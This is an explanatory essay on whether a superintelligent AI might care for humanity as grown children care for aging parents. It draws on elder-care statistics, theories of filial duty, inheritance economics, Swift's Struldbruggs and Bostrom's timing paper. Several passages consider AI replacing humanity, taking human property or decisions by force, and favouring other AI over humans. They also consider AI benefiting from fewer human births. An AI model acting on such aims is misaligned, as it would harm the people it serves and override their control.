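# Caring for aging parents for a time and caring for humanity without end: what the difference means for AI

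## What is the comparison with elder care, and where does its time limit come from?

A superintelligent AI would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Humans could no longer force such an AI to do anything and would have little to offer it in trade, so people who expect superintelligent AI have to explain what would happen to humans. One hopeful answer is that AI might look after its makers the way grown children often look after parents who have become weaker and slower than they are, even though the parents can neither compel nor repay them. A caretaker AI is an AI system, or a society of them, that supports humans and is far more capable than they are.

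The brain researcher Jared Reser states the comparison plainly in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* (2022), a long text that Reser has kept adding to. Most of it describes a computer architecture modelled on human short-term memory, but one part discusses how to raise an AI to be kind. Reser expects a human-level AI to redesign itself repeatedly, until human intellect is to it roughly what an insect's is to us. As a reason it might still look out for us, Reser notes that many people "feel compelled to take care of their senile older parents", and says we should want AI to feel a similar pull, strong enough that it spends some of its resources on being humanity's advocate and caretaker.

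In that passage, people have to bring the feeling about. Reser thinks the AI will still depend on humans for a limited early period, and that they should use this time to treat it as good parents would, with steady affection, mild discipline and no threat of discarding it for a newer model. Engineers might add reward circuits modelled on oxytocin, a hormone that strengthens bonds between mammals. The AI should also base part of its identity on being humanity's descendant. Later in the text, Reser is more confident and simply predicts that AI will be a good son or daughter.

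Reser also calls AI "our first heir" in a proposal for a machine that would preserve civilization if humans went extinct. Elsewhere he welcomes replacement, the outcome in which humans cease to exist and AI systems remain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier pictured humanity as a parent going into retirement. Reser's use of the family comparison therefore includes care, inheritance and replacement. In a real family, care and inheritance fit together easily because the parent's death separates them, but no such event need separate them in humanity's case.

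Critics doubt that an AI would have filial feelings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, holds that it would neither love nor hate people and could find other uses for their atoms. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) raises the possibility that AI would see humans as a passing stage of evolution, unfit to survive. These critics may be right, but they doubt that the care would ever start, and the question here is what follows if it does.

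### How long elder care lasts

Care for an aging parent is short compared with a life. *Long-Term Services and Supports for Older Americans* (2022) projects how much help Americans turning 65 between 2021 and 2025 will need before they die. ASPE, a planning office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, produced the projections with the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Their model starts from a representative sample of people and simulates their lives year by year, including marriage, work, the onset of disability, recovery from it, and death. A person counts as having serious needs only if they are expected to need help for at least 90 days with two or more of six basic activities (eating, bathing, dressing, using the toilet, moving in and out of a bed or chair, and continence), or if they need substantial supervision because of severe cognitive impairment.

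On average, these people have 20.5 years left to live and will spend 3.1 of them in serious need. The 3.1-year average counts the 44% who never reach serious need as zero. Among those who do reach it, the average is 5.4 years, which is the better figure for a son or daughter who ends up providing care. Of the whole group, 12% will need help for less than a year, 8% for one to two years, 15% for two to five, and 22% for more than five.

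Groups that live longer do not always need care for longer. Women have on average 21.9 years left and 3.6 years of serious need, compared with 19.1 and 2.5 for men. The pattern reverses with income. The richest fifth have 23.2 years left and 2.8 years of need, while the poorest fifth have 18.2 and 3.8. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because a 2016 version of the model gave an average of 2.0 years of need instead of 3.1. ASPE attributes the change to new data, revised definitions and many technical adjustments. A looser definition of need would also raise the share of people who count as needing care. But no revision of this kind could make the care open-ended, because years of need cannot exceed remaining years of life.

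Surveys of caregivers give a similar length. *Family Caregivers of Adults Age 50-Plus* (2026), produced by AARP, the American organisation for older people, and the National Alliance for Caregiving, puts the average at five years for people looking after someone aged 50 or over, up from 3.9 years in 2020. AARP describes this as the years of care people had provided at the time of the survey, so it includes care that had not yet ended. The questionnaire for AARP's *Caregiving in the U.S. 2020* (2020) asked people how long they had been providing care or, if they had stopped, how long they had provided it, so a daughter three years into what will become seven years of care is counted as having provided three.

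Counting unfinished care in this way lowers the average, but another effect raises it. A survey is more likely to include long periods of care than short ones, because the long ones are under way on more days. Suppose half of all families provide care for one year and half for nine, so the true average is five. On any given day, the nine-year carers outnumber the one-year carers nine to one, and people in each group are on average halfway through. The nine-year carers would report an average of 4.5 years and the one-year carers half a year, so the survey average would be 4.1, which is too low. With a few very long cases among many short ones, it would be too high. The survey's five-year figure is therefore a rough guide, though it is reassuringly close to ASPE's 5.4, which comes from a quite different method.

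Only 47% of carers in the wider 2025 survey were looking after a parent or parent-in-law, according to Generations' *The New Face of Family Caregiving*. The 2020 edition gives a separate figure for this group, whose care had lasted 4.0 years on average, almost the same as care for everyone aged 50 or over.

The 2020 survey also suggests that elder care is short because it starts late in life and ends with death. Care had lasted 7.9 years on average when the person receiving it was between 18 and 49, compared with 3.9 years when the person was 50 or over. Among people who had been caring for five years or more, 12% were looking after their own adult child, compared with 4% of other carers. Part of the reason is that younger people in care more often have developmental disorders, which begin early and do not go away. But age also matters in its own right. The parents and parents-in-law in the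 survey were 76 on average, and a person who first needs serious help late in life has few years left to live.

Caring for an aging parent is bounded care, meaning care that people expect to end within a limited time because the person receiving it will die. The carer doesn't know the date, and sometimes the care stops earlier because the parent recovers or someone else takes over, but the carer knows it will end. Carers who find the years hard, as the 64% who report emotional stress in the John A. Hartford Foundation's *NAC and AARP Report* presumably do, can still plan around that end.

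### Three ways of never dying off

Humanity has no such built-in end. But "never dies off" can mean three different things, and each requires something different from a caretaker.

Ordinarily, individuals die and births renew the population. To illustrate how brain activity persists while its parts change, Reser points out that over the next year many people will die and some will be born, but most of those alive today will still be here. After enough years, everyone now living will be dead, but humanity will still exist. A caretaker AI would see every person in its care die and would never finish caring. Within little more than a century, everyone who helped make it would be dead, and it would be looking after people younger than itself.

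Alternatively, people might stop dying and have no more children. This is the nearest match to a parent who lives forever, and medicine that halted aging would bring it closer. But the caretaker's task would still end eventually unless people also stopped dying from other causes, such as accidents. If nobody aged but accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the average life would last about 2,000 years, and with no births a population of eight billion would shrink to its last survivor after roughly 46,000 years.

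People might also stop dying while children are still being born. The population would then grow for as long as births continued. At 100 million births a year, it would gain 100 billion people in a thousand years. The care would have no end date, and the number of people to care for would keep growing.

Indefinite care has no expected end date, though it may fail or stop. An asteroid, a war or a long shortage of births could end humanity even under the most devoted caretaker. But aging limits how long any parent can be cared for, while nothing in the nature of a population sets such a limit. Renewal through births is the case that matters most, since it needs no new medicine and is how humanity already continues.

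### One person and a population

Most of a parent's life is past by the time their children take over the care, and the need for care usually grows as death approaches. A population does not grow old merely by lasting, so the length of time humanity has existed is no reason to think it is nearing its end.

If everyone in a steady population of eight billion reached 65 and then fared as ASPE projects for Americans, they would live another 20.5 years on average, with 3.1 of those years in serious need of care. The average life would last 85.5 years, and about 94 million people would be born each year while the same number died. At any moment, 21% of the population would be under 18, and about 3.6%, or 290 million people, would be in serious need of care. Those proportions would be the same in the hundredth year as in the hundred-thousandth. Each of the 290 million would receive bounded care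 that ends after a few years, but the total would never fall, because others would grow old and take their places.

A family can expect its elder care to end one day, but a country's health ministry cannot, because more people grow old as others die. ASPE projects that the number of Americans aged 65 and over with significant disabilities will rise from 7.6 million in 2020 to almost 14.7 million in 2065, by which time most of the original 7.6 million will have died. The comparison between AI and a grown child therefore works fairly well for each old person but not for humanity as a whole.

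The comparison also fails to match the reason for the care. Reser's senile parent needs help because the parent has lost abilities, while humanity would need a caretaker AI because the AI had gained them. A healthy woman of 20 would be about as far behind such a system as her grandmother, so she would depend on it from birth to death, and so would her children.

Since humanity always includes the young, one might prefer to compare it to a child. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, does so, with AI as the mother. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself". This comparison emphasizes the caretaker's devotion and does not depend on a debt to aging makers. Yet ordinary parenting also has a natural end, since children learn to manage without their mothers. Humans, at least as they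 are now, would not grow up to match a superintelligent AI. The care might even hold them back. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that a powerful AI could in effect spoil people and make them passive. Elder care ends when the parent dies, and parenting ends when the child becomes independent, but a caretaker AI could count on neither.

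What changes when care has no end date? Does the duty that grown children owe their parents extend to care without end? What happens to an inheritance if the older generation never dies, what would the support cost, and could any arrangement last that long? What should care aim for when there is no end to prepare for? Does the comparison support or undermine the claim that AI should succeed humanity, whether by taking over the decisions that shape the future or by remaining after humans are gone, perhaps because people who were well cared for had too few children?

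## Does a child's duty to a parent run out?

In an ordinary family, nobody finds out whether the duty to care for a parent would ever have run out, because the parent dies first. A daughter who cares for her mother until her mother dies may have done everything she owed, or she may have owed more that she can no longer give. To separate the two cases, imagine a parent who grows old and needy but never dies. How long the child would have to keep caring for that parent depends on the source of filial duty, which is what grown children owe their parents because they are their children.

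### Debt and gratitude

The simplest theory treats the duty as a debt. Parents put time, money and energy into a child that they could have used for something else. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* explains, the child then owes repayment, whether or not the parents need it and whether or not the child is able to give it. Suppose a mother put 20,000 hours into raising her daughter, and the daughter gives back ten hours a week from the age of 50. She will finish after about 38 years, at 88. A mother who lived forever would therefore get all her hours back, and her daughter would then owe her no more than she owes a stranger. The debt can seem endless because most mothers would die long before it was repaid.

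Few philosophers defend the theory in this simple form. *Duties to Aging Parents* gives two common reasons for rejecting it: parents have a duty to do much of what they do for their children, and young children cannot voluntarily accept what they receive. The second reason is harder to answer. People have some duties they never chose, such as pulling a drowning toddler out of a shallow pond, but a passer-by has that duty because the toddler needs help, not because of any loan.

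*On dementia, duties, and daughters* adds that nobody can put a figure on most of what parents give, and that a debt with no fixed amount can never be settled. But a debt may be finite even if nobody can state its amount, and a daughter who had looked after her mother for 300 years would surely have settled hers. A caretaker AI could settle its debt much faster. If building it had cost a trillion dollars, and its help were worth $1,000 a year to each of eight billion people, it would have repaid that cost in about six and a half weeks.

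Gratitude differs from repayment because it responds to the giver's kindness, not the size of the gift. The philosopher Simon Keller thinks gratitude usually runs out. A card or some flowers are normally enough to show it, while filial duty goes on, so he concludes that filial duty must have another source. Hunt (2020), in *What grounds special treatment between siblings?*, agrees that gratitude has an end, and gives the example of thanking a former boss for a superb reference, where a letter and a bottle of wine are enough.

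Other philosophers think that gratitude can last a lifetime without becoming a burden. If a stranger risks her life to save a drowning man, he may never be able to thank her enough, but he need only go on thanking her and treating her kindly. On this view, a son would still owe his mother gratitude after a thousand years, though it might require no more than regular visits. Fred Berger, in an influential 1975 account of gratitude, also held that it cannot require people to give up control over the shape of their own lives. Brynn Welch defends the gratitude theory against Keller but objects that it leaves unclear whether a child should send flowers or pay for expensive medical care, and that it might require only a feeling.

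An AI might not owe its makers gratitude in the first place. Berger thinks children owe none for benefits their parents gave for selfish reasons, such as keeping up the family's social position, and Welch thinks they owe none to parents who gave expecting repayment. Companies build AI systems largely to sell their services. Even Reser's proposal, to treat a young AI with steady affection so that it will look after people later, resembles an investment. Mixed motives need not rule out gratitude, since many loving parents also hope for help in old age. But the more the makers' affection is meant to secure care, the less the AI would owe them for it.

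### Friendship and special goods

Jane English asked in 1979 what grown children owe their parents, and her answer was "nothing". She thought good parents act out of love and not to create debts, but that children should still do for their parents what they would do for friends, depending on what each side needs and is able to give. These duties last as long as the friendship does. A son would still have a duty to help his mother after a thousand years if they were still close, but he could stop after fifty if they had drifted apart.

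Keller replies that nobody can excuse neglecting their parents by saying they have grown apart. English accepts that the duties end with the relationship, and even suggests that repaying parents afterwards might disrespect that relationship. A defender could say that people still owe something to friends they were once close to, but after several centuries that might not be much. Joseph Kupfer doubts that parents and children can be friends, because parents shape who the child becomes and the child's habit of deferring to them persists into adulthood, so the two never become equals. A caretaker AI and the people it supported would be much further from equality.

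Keller developed the special-goods theory to avoid such problems. A special good is something a parent can get from almost no one but their child, or a child from almost no one but their parent. Hearing regularly from the daughter one raised is a special good, but a lift to the shops is not, because a taxi driver can provide it. On Keller's theory, a child should provide a special good if the parent needs it, the child can provide it, and the parent has given the child special goods in the past or still does. The duty arises again whenever these conditions hold, even if the child has already fulfilled it many times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the conditions can hold for as long as the parent is alive, so if the parent never died, the duty might never end.

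The duty that would last is mostly to keep the parent company. Medicine and housing count as special goods only where the parent cannot get them elsewhere, for example in a society that makes no provision for old people. The duty might also end while the parent was still alive. *‘I am your son, mother’* (de Vries, 2019) cites a British survey in which 42% of respondents saw no point in keeping up contact with a person who could no longer recognise them. The philosopher Claudia Mills agrees that the duty to visit ends at that stage, because the relationship it depended on has gone. Keller's theory implies the same if the parent no longer gains anything special from the visits.

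But de Vries argues that many such parents still benefit from their children's visits. Some miss a regular visitor even when they no longer know she is their daughter. Children also know which subjects, gestures and songs their parents enjoy. And many parents would have wanted the visits to continue when they could still decide. If de Vries is right, the duty continues in these families because the visits still give the parent something that few other people could.

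Keller places the duty within a reciprocal relationship, and Welch finds a deeper problem in what this requires of the parent. If both sides must keep giving, a rich daughter owes nothing to a mother with dementia who can no longer give her anything, which seems callous. If past giving is enough, Keller cannot easily explain why parents who disown a child for no good reason lose part of their claim. A caretaker AI's duty would end almost at once if humans had to keep giving, because they would have little to offer it. If past giving were enough, the duty would protect only people who had once given the AI something.

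### When the parent has died

In the Confucian tradition, filial duty continues after the parent's death. In passage 2.5 of the *Analects*, the best-known source for these ideas, Confucius says that children should serve their parents according to ritual while they live and, when they die, bury them and sacrifice to them according to ritual. The *Analects* is a collection of sayings and conversations that came together over two or three centuries, and scholars doubt that much of it records Confucius's own words (Eno 2015, *Analects of Confucius*). Cecilia Wee, who compares Confucian and modern theories, thinks that analyses like Keller's do not capture the Confucian ideas well (discussed in Manyul 2014).

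In passage 17.21 of *《论语》(四)中·英对照版*, a Chinese and English edition of the *Analects*, a student named Zai Wo suggests mourning a parent for one year instead of the customary three. He argues that people who give up ritual and music for three years will lose them, and that one year is a natural cycle, in which the old grain runs out and the new grain comes up. Confucius asks whether Zai Wo would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing embroidered clothes after a year. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead. But after Zai Wo leaves, Confucius criticizes his lack of virtue and points out that children do not leave their parents' arms until they are three years old.

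Mourning a parent for three years because the parent carried the child for three years looks a lot like repayment, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Confucius's talk of debt as being about gratitude and piety. Either way, the mourning stops at three years. In the Chinese Text Project's *Filial Piety in Mourning for Parents*, a chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius explains that this is "to show the people that it must have an end".

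Daily care and then three years of abstinence came to an end, and the duties that remained were much lighter. Sons made offerings in spring and autumn. The Chinese Text Project's *Ji Yi*, a chapter on sacrifice from the *Book of Rites*, explains lifelong mourning as setting aside ordinary work on the anniversary of the death. It also warns against sacrificing too often, because this leads to irreverence. Rulers had to do more, and kept special fields, herds and silkworms for the purpose, but for most people the duty would have taken a few days a year. Even these offerings did not all go on forever, since the rules provided for removing some ancestors' tablets from the temple.

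If the parent never died, the daily care would continue. In the Chinese Text Project's *Nei Ze*, another chapter of the *Book of Rites*, Confucius's follower Zengzi says that a filial son serves his parents to the end of life, by which he means the son's life, not the parents'. For a human son, that is a few decades at most. An AI that could run indefinitely would have no such limit, but once its makers had died, it would owe them only remembrance. It could meet that duty for a million years by keeping up the offerings, with almost no effort, and never help hungry people born later.

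### People who did not make the AI

Filial duty is a duty to particular people, so a caretaker AI's duty would depend on who counted as its parents. Fenton (2017), in *Who counts as a parent for the purposes of filial obligations?*, argues that parents are the people who met the child's needs, nurtured the child and took a long-term interest in the child's development. A biological father who leaves soon after the birth does not qualify, but a stepfather who raises the child does. By this standard, the AI's parents would be the people who trained and looked after it, and probably not the millions whose writing it learned from. If there were 100,000 of them, they would be one in 80,000 of the people now alive. A filial duty would therefore exclude almost everyone, and it would cover no one alive after the last of them died.

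A girl born two hundred years after the AI will have done nothing to build it, raise it or make sacrifices for it. The AI cannot owe her repayment or gratitude, because she never gave it anything or did it a kindness. She also doesn't meet Keller's condition that the parent has provided special goods. The AI could become her friend, but under English's theory it has no duty to begin the friendship.

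Even if later generations inherited their ancestors' claim to an AI's care, the AI would still finish fulfilling it, because a claim does not grow when it passes to an heir. When a lender dies, the borrower owes the estate the same amount as before. Claims to filial care also do not normally pass to heirs. If a mother leaves everything to her neighbour, her son does not have to look after the neighbour in old age. Later generations might instead become parents themselves by raising new AI systems, but a caretaker AI that could build and train its own successors would not need them to do so.

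### Other reasons to care for later generations

Perhaps the parent is humanity itself. People feel that they owe something to a university or a country long after the individuals who helped them have gone, and an AI might similarly owe something to the human lineage. This parent would never die, but the AI's duty could still end once it had returned what it owed, and gratitude might still require very little. The AI could also fulfill a duty to the lineage without helping each of its members, for example by keeping the lineage going with ten thousand healthy people and leaving everyone else without help.

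It may be better to think of later humans as the AI's younger relatives. Hunt points out that gratitude cannot explain why small children should treat their siblings well before receiving any benefit from them. Hunt argues that siblings' duties instead serve the family's goal, which is for every member to feel that they belong with every other. Nobody chooses these duties, they have no end date, and they extend to taking an interest in nieces and nephews.

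An AI could owe such duties to people born long after its makers had died, but the duties are modest. Hunt thinks siblings should buy groceries for a brother who is going hungry, but need not help him with the deposit on a house. The argument also works only if the AI and humans are one family. Hunt describes parents building a feeling of belonging through shared play, hobbies and traditions, and it is not obvious that anything similar would make an AI feel it belonged with people it had never met.

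The makers' wishes could also give the AI a reason to care for their descendants. In the Chinese Text Project's translation, Zengzi says that a filial son will love what his parents loved, even their dogs and horses, and still more the people they valued. Even after their parents die, sons should also keep their regard for a younger half-brother the parents were fond of. Similarly, de Vries says that people can honour what parents with dementia wanted when they could still decide, much as they carry out a will.

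But makers may want different things, and one who shared Reser's enthusiasm for replacement might not want later humans to receive care. Following parents' wishes can also go badly wrong. The same chapter of the *Book of Rites* tells a son to divorce a wife he approves of if his parents dislike her, and people living in a thousand years might not want a few engineers from this century to have such influence over them. Those future people would also have no claim of their own to the AI's care, because the AI would owe it to its dead makers. An executor can carry out a dead person's wishes without being a relative, so a duty to follow the makers' wishes doesn't always depend on family. But the family comparison is the main reason for an AI to put its makers' wishes ahead of other people's.

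A promise can create a duty without a family tie. The AI could promise its makers to support humans for as long as any exist, or make a promise to each new person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Special Obligations* points out that someone who lived long enough could have made promises to every moral being on the planet. No human could do this, but an AI that talked to everyone might. A promise can also last as long as the promiser chooses, even forever. But it would be unclear whether an AI had promised freely if its developers had trained it to promise, and whether the promise would bind the systems that replaced it.

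Power over other people can also create duties. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour because developers control how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. These are the duties of a fiduciary, someone entrusted with another person's interests. Lange assigns them to developers, not to the AI, but the argument might also apply to a caretaker AI that took over that control.

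In *The Endless Umbilical Cord*, Weinberg gives a similar reason for thinking that parents' duties to their children last a lifetime: by creating the children, parents exposed them to lifelong risks. If people had come to depend on an AI's farms and hospitals, the AI would have exposed them and each new generation to the risk of losing both. In Weinberg's argument the duty belongs to whoever creates the risk, so it would not matter whether the AI was humanity's child.

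The simplest ground for a duty to later humans is that they will be people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* (2002) contrasts duties to friends or family with natural duties, which everyone has to all persons simply because they are persons. The passer-by at the pond has a duty to save the toddler whether or not they are related. Hunt notes that if only one person can give food to someone who is starving, that person plausibly has a duty to do so, whether the two are siblings or strangers. A caretaker AI would often be the only one able to help. Its duty would extend to everyone, whatever their part in making the AI, and would last as long as there were people. It would not require that more people be born, which matters if humanity is heading for fade-out.

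But a natural duty does not put humans first. A daughter may spend money on her mother that would do more good for strangers, and her filial duty helps to justify that choice. If an AI owed humans only what it owed all persons, humans would have to share its help with any AI systems that also counted as persons, and might get little of it. Filial duty would give the AI's makers priority, but only while they lived. A promise could also give priority to people born later, but somebody would have to persuade the AI to make it.

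## What happens to inheritance when the older generation never leaves?

When a mother dies, her children stop supporting her, her property passes to her heirs, and somebody else takes over the decisions she still made about the house or the family business. Some families settle part of this earlier, for example when a mother signs over her house or gives a son power of attorney, and her death settles the rest all at once. If she never died, the family would have to decide separately how long to support her, when her children would get the house, and who would run the business.

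Humanity is like this undying mother because new generations replace the old. When individual people die, their property ordinarily goes to other people, not to AI. Reser calls AI our first heir, but an heir inherits when someone dies, and humanity as a whole has no expected date of death. AI could still acquire property and authority by gift, trade, law or force while humans went on living and needing support.

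### Dead in law at eighty

Jonathan Swift imagined a country with this problem in the third part of *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). Gulliver hears that in Luggnagg a child is occasionally born with a red spot over the left eyebrow, which means the child will never die. The kingdom has about 1,100 of these people, called Struldbruggs. Gulliver is delighted, and thinks that if he were one, he would save carefully and become the richest man in the kingdom in about 200 years. Then his hosts explain that Struldbruggs keep aging. By 90 they have lost their teeth, hair and sense of taste, and they forget the names of their closest friends.

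In *Gulliver's Travels*, the law treats the immortal Struldbruggs as dead once they turn 80. Their heirs inherit their estates at once, leaving them a small allowance, and the public supports those who are poor. They can no longer hold positions of trust or paid jobs, buy or lease land, or testify in court. Property and authority pass to others as they would at death, but the Struldbruggs must be supported forever.

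Swift's reason, given in the chapter's last paragraph, is that old age makes people greedy, so the immortals would in time own the whole country and take over its government. Because they have lost the ability to govern, this would ruin everyone. Gulliver's savings plan shows how they could come to own so much. Money earning 3% a year would grow about 370-fold in 200 years if nobody spent or divided it, whereas most families split a fortune among several heirs in each generation.

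The law also leaves Struldbruggs with almost no way to defend their allowance. It is so small that they have to beg, and because begging is illegal, they ask strangers for a "token of remembrance" instead. They cannot testify in court against someone who cheats them. Struldbruggs feel no affection for descendants beyond their grandchildren, and their children are mortal, so within a century or so their estates belong to people who hardly know them. After 200 years the language has changed so much that they can barely talk to their neighbours. The story illustrates a general risk that people who give up property and authority while still needing support must rely on the goodwill of whoever takes over. Swift was mocking the wish to live forever, though, and his story is not evidence of how a real law would work.

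If AI came to make the decisions that shape the future and kept people fed, humans would be in much the same position. Swift's reason for the law would apply less well to them, because they would have lost no abilities and would only be less able than AI. If that were reason enough, any group could claim the property of a less able one.

Retired people today keep their savings and their votes, and younger workers pay towards their pensions and medical care. This may be partly because their children hope to inherit and partly because the workers expect to retire too.

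### Waiting for an inheritance

Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985), in *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, worked out how parents might use an inheritance to get their children's attention. Suppose a widow has $200,000 and wants each of her two daughters to visit every week. She tells them that if both do, they will share the money equally. If only one does, the other will get nothing. If neither does, the one who visits more often will get everything. Each daughter will visit weekly as long as $100,000 is worth more to her than the trouble of visiting.

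The threat works because the widow loves both daughters and would be fairly content to leave everything to either. With an only child, she would have to threaten to leave the money to someone she cares about much less, and the child would not believe her. The model therefore requires at least two believable heirs. The widow must also keep her wealth in forms that will outlast her, such as a house or savings, rather than a pension that stops when she dies.

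Bernheim and colleagues tested the model on a survey that followed older Americans from 1969. They had 1,166 observations of married couples whose children had all left home, and their main test used the 855 with two or more children. They measured attention by how many of the children visited or phoned, giving weekly contact four times the weight of monthly contact. In a simple comparison, they found no clear link between attention and the wealth parents could leave.

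But parents who get on well with their children may also save more for them, which would make the comparison harder to interpret. The economists therefore used only the part of each couple's wealth that lifetime earnings predicted, since earnings probably depend much less on how well the family gets on. This made the estimated effect about eight times as large, and it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Parents with more wealth to leave got more attention, while those with more pension and social security wealth got less. The second result helps rule out the explanation that children simply like visiting rich parents, or that rich parents pay for the travel.

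Later research has found weaker support. *Inter vivos transfers and exchange*, which reviews the evidence, lists Perozek's *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive* (1998) among studies that found no sign of an exchange. It also points out that most parents divide their estates equally, which is odd if they are paying for attention that their children give unequally.

Behrman and Rosenzweig (2002), in *Parental Allocations to Children*, looked more closely at equal division, using 265 pairs of Minnesota twins who had lost both parents. Each person reported their own inheritance and their twin's. The amounts that two twins said they had received differed by about $9,200 on average, while the average inheritance was about $16,300. Yet 92% of people said their twin had inherited the same amount as they had. By comparing the two sets of answers, Behrman and Rosenzweig estimated that nearly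 all of the gap came from reporting errors, and that real differences between twins made up only 0.6% of the variation in inheritances.

Twins with a living parent did not visit equally often. If they had been competing for an inheritance, one twin's circumstances should have affected how often the other visited, but Behrman and Rosenzweig found no significant effect of this kind. They conclude that children do not believe threats of disinheritance, if parents make them at all. However, only twins with a living parent reported visits, and only twins without one reported inheritances, so the study does not track both in the same families.

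Other data show that some parents do reward care. *Bequests and informal long-term care* (2017) used interviews about older Americans who had died, and found that children who had looked after a parent were more likely to inherit and inherited more. A child who gave more care than the others also received a larger share. In Europe, *Bequest Division* (Lekfuangfu, Olivera and Van Kerm, 2025) found that between 4% and 23% of estates were divided unequally, depending on the country, and that unequal division was more likely where the children had given different amounts of care. Light and McGarry's *Why Parents Play Favorites* examined mothers' plans and found that relatively few intended to treat their children differently. Those who did were as likely to mention a child's needs as anything the child had done for them.

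These studies suggest that most parents leave equal shares whatever their children do, while a minority leave more to the child who helped most. Even when a will is unequal, the larger share may not have motivated the care, since a mother may reward a daughter who would have looked after her anyway. Inheritance probably encourages some care, but most grown children who care for a parent must have other reasons.

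If the parent never died, this encouragement would disappear. To an heir who can earn 3% a year on savings, $100,000 due in five years is worth about $86,000 now. The same sum due in a century is worth about $5,200, and an inheritance that never comes is worth nothing. All the parent's wealth would then be like the pensions in the 1985 study, which children could not inherit.

A caretaker AI might not have the affection that keeps most children visiting, so the lack of an inheritance might affect its care more than theirs. But an inheritance would be a poor way to secure its care even if humanity could offer one. A single dominant AI would have no rival heir to lose it to, and an AI that could take human property by force would not need to wait for it. An heir also gains when the parent dies sooner. If AI were to inherit the Earth after the last human died, it would have a reason to hope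 that people had fewer children. Paying it regularly for its work would avoid this problem, since it would earn more the longer humans survived.

### Carers who will grow old

Most workers who pay for pensions are supporting people who will leave them nothing. In 1958, the economist Paul Samuelson explained why these workers might still benefit, using what economists now call an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation is old while the next is working. In a simplified version, everyone works for one stage of life, producing 100 sacks of grain, and is retired for the next, producing none. Grain rots between the two stages, so workers can't store it for old age. They also can't lend it to the old, who would die before repaying it. Without support from younger workers, they would eat well while working and starve in retirement.

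They can solve the problem if each worker in every generation gives 40 sacks to the old. Each person then has 60 sacks while working and, in a steady population, 40 in retirement. If each generation were a quarter larger than the one before, retired people would receive 50 sacks for the 40 they had given. Samuelson's own model had two working stages and one of retirement, but there too the return on what workers give equals the population's growth rate.

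Workers who give grain to the old later get grain from people who were not yet working when they gave it, so each generation has to trust that there will be another. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, its workers would have nothing to gain from giving. The workers before them would then expect nothing in retirement and have no reason to give either, and so on back to the present. A humanity with no expected end is therefore well placed to support its old people.

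A caretaker AI would be outside this arrangement. If it did not age, it would give 40 sacks in every period and never receive any, so the lack of an end date would only increase its losses.

In *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), the philosopher Norman Daniels argues that such transfers are fair because everyone ages. Treating people differently by age is unlike treating them differently by race, because a person who lives long enough passes through every age. Spending less on workers and more on the retired can be like moving money from one part of a life to another. In his prudential lifespan account, Daniels therefore asks how prudent people would spread a fair share of resources over a whole life if they did not know how old they were. They would set something aside for old age, though they might spend less on extending life at 90 than on saving it at 30.

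The law of Luggnagg fails this test, because a prudent person who might turn out to be a Struldbrugg would probably not choose 80 comfortable years followed by endless poverty. But Struldbruggs are born with a mark on their foreheads, so people without one know they will never have to live on the allowance. An AI that did not age would be in the same position as those people, since it could plan prudently for its own life without setting anything aside for human needs. Someone could still ask what rules it would choose if it did not know whether it was a human or an AI, but choosing on that basis would require it to be fair to others, whereas Daniels could start from what people would want for themselves.

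An AI might expect a different kind of old age, in which newer systems overtake it within a few years. It might therefore want a rule that protects the outdated, and humans would be the first to benefit. That would give it a selfish reason to support humans, but only if the rule had to include them. Societies that protected the property of the old also allowed slavery, and English law long gave husbands control of much of their wives' property. The men who made those rules expected to grow old, but not to become slaves or wives. AI systems could similarly protect outdated AI and leave humans out, or upgrade older systems so that none became outdated.

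### When nobody makes room

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts an end to aging among the main benefits of superintelligent AI. About 170,000 people die each day, many of them from diseases that such an AI might cure. Bostrom assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, they would live about 1,400 more years on average.

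Bostrom then asks how large a risk of immediate extinction would cancel this gain. If launching the AI now would kill everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that aging ends. If medicine added only 20 years, (1 − x) × 60 would have to be greater than 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

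Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk as high as this 97% break-even figure. In more detailed versions of the model, safety research reduces the danger over time, and the best choice is often to wait a few months or years. According to a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper also leaves out important factors that a full judgement would need. Critics still object to advice that favors haste. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, Haggstrom might gain a great deal from an early cure for aging, but worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

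Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The comparison suits people now alive, who will all die if nothing changes, but not humanity, which has no such fatal condition because children replace the people who die. In a 2026 interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Steven Levy of WIRED made the similar point that if AI killed everyone, no more people would be born. Bostrom replied that this had concerned him a great deal, but that the paper covered only what would be best for people who already exist.

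If the operation succeeded, the young would have to wait much longer for their turn. At a death rate of 0.07%, a post held for life would become vacant about once every 1,400 years. A steady population of eight billion would have only 5.6 million births a year, compared with 94 million if people lived 85.5 years. Children under 18 would make up a little over 1% of the population instead of 21%.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought humanity would suffer a serious loss if the older generation never left. In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), he argued that people have to die to make room for newcomers, who see the world for the first time and wonder at things their elders take for granted, and that long experience cannot replace this freshness. He therefore regarded death as a blessing for humanity, even though it is a burden for each person.

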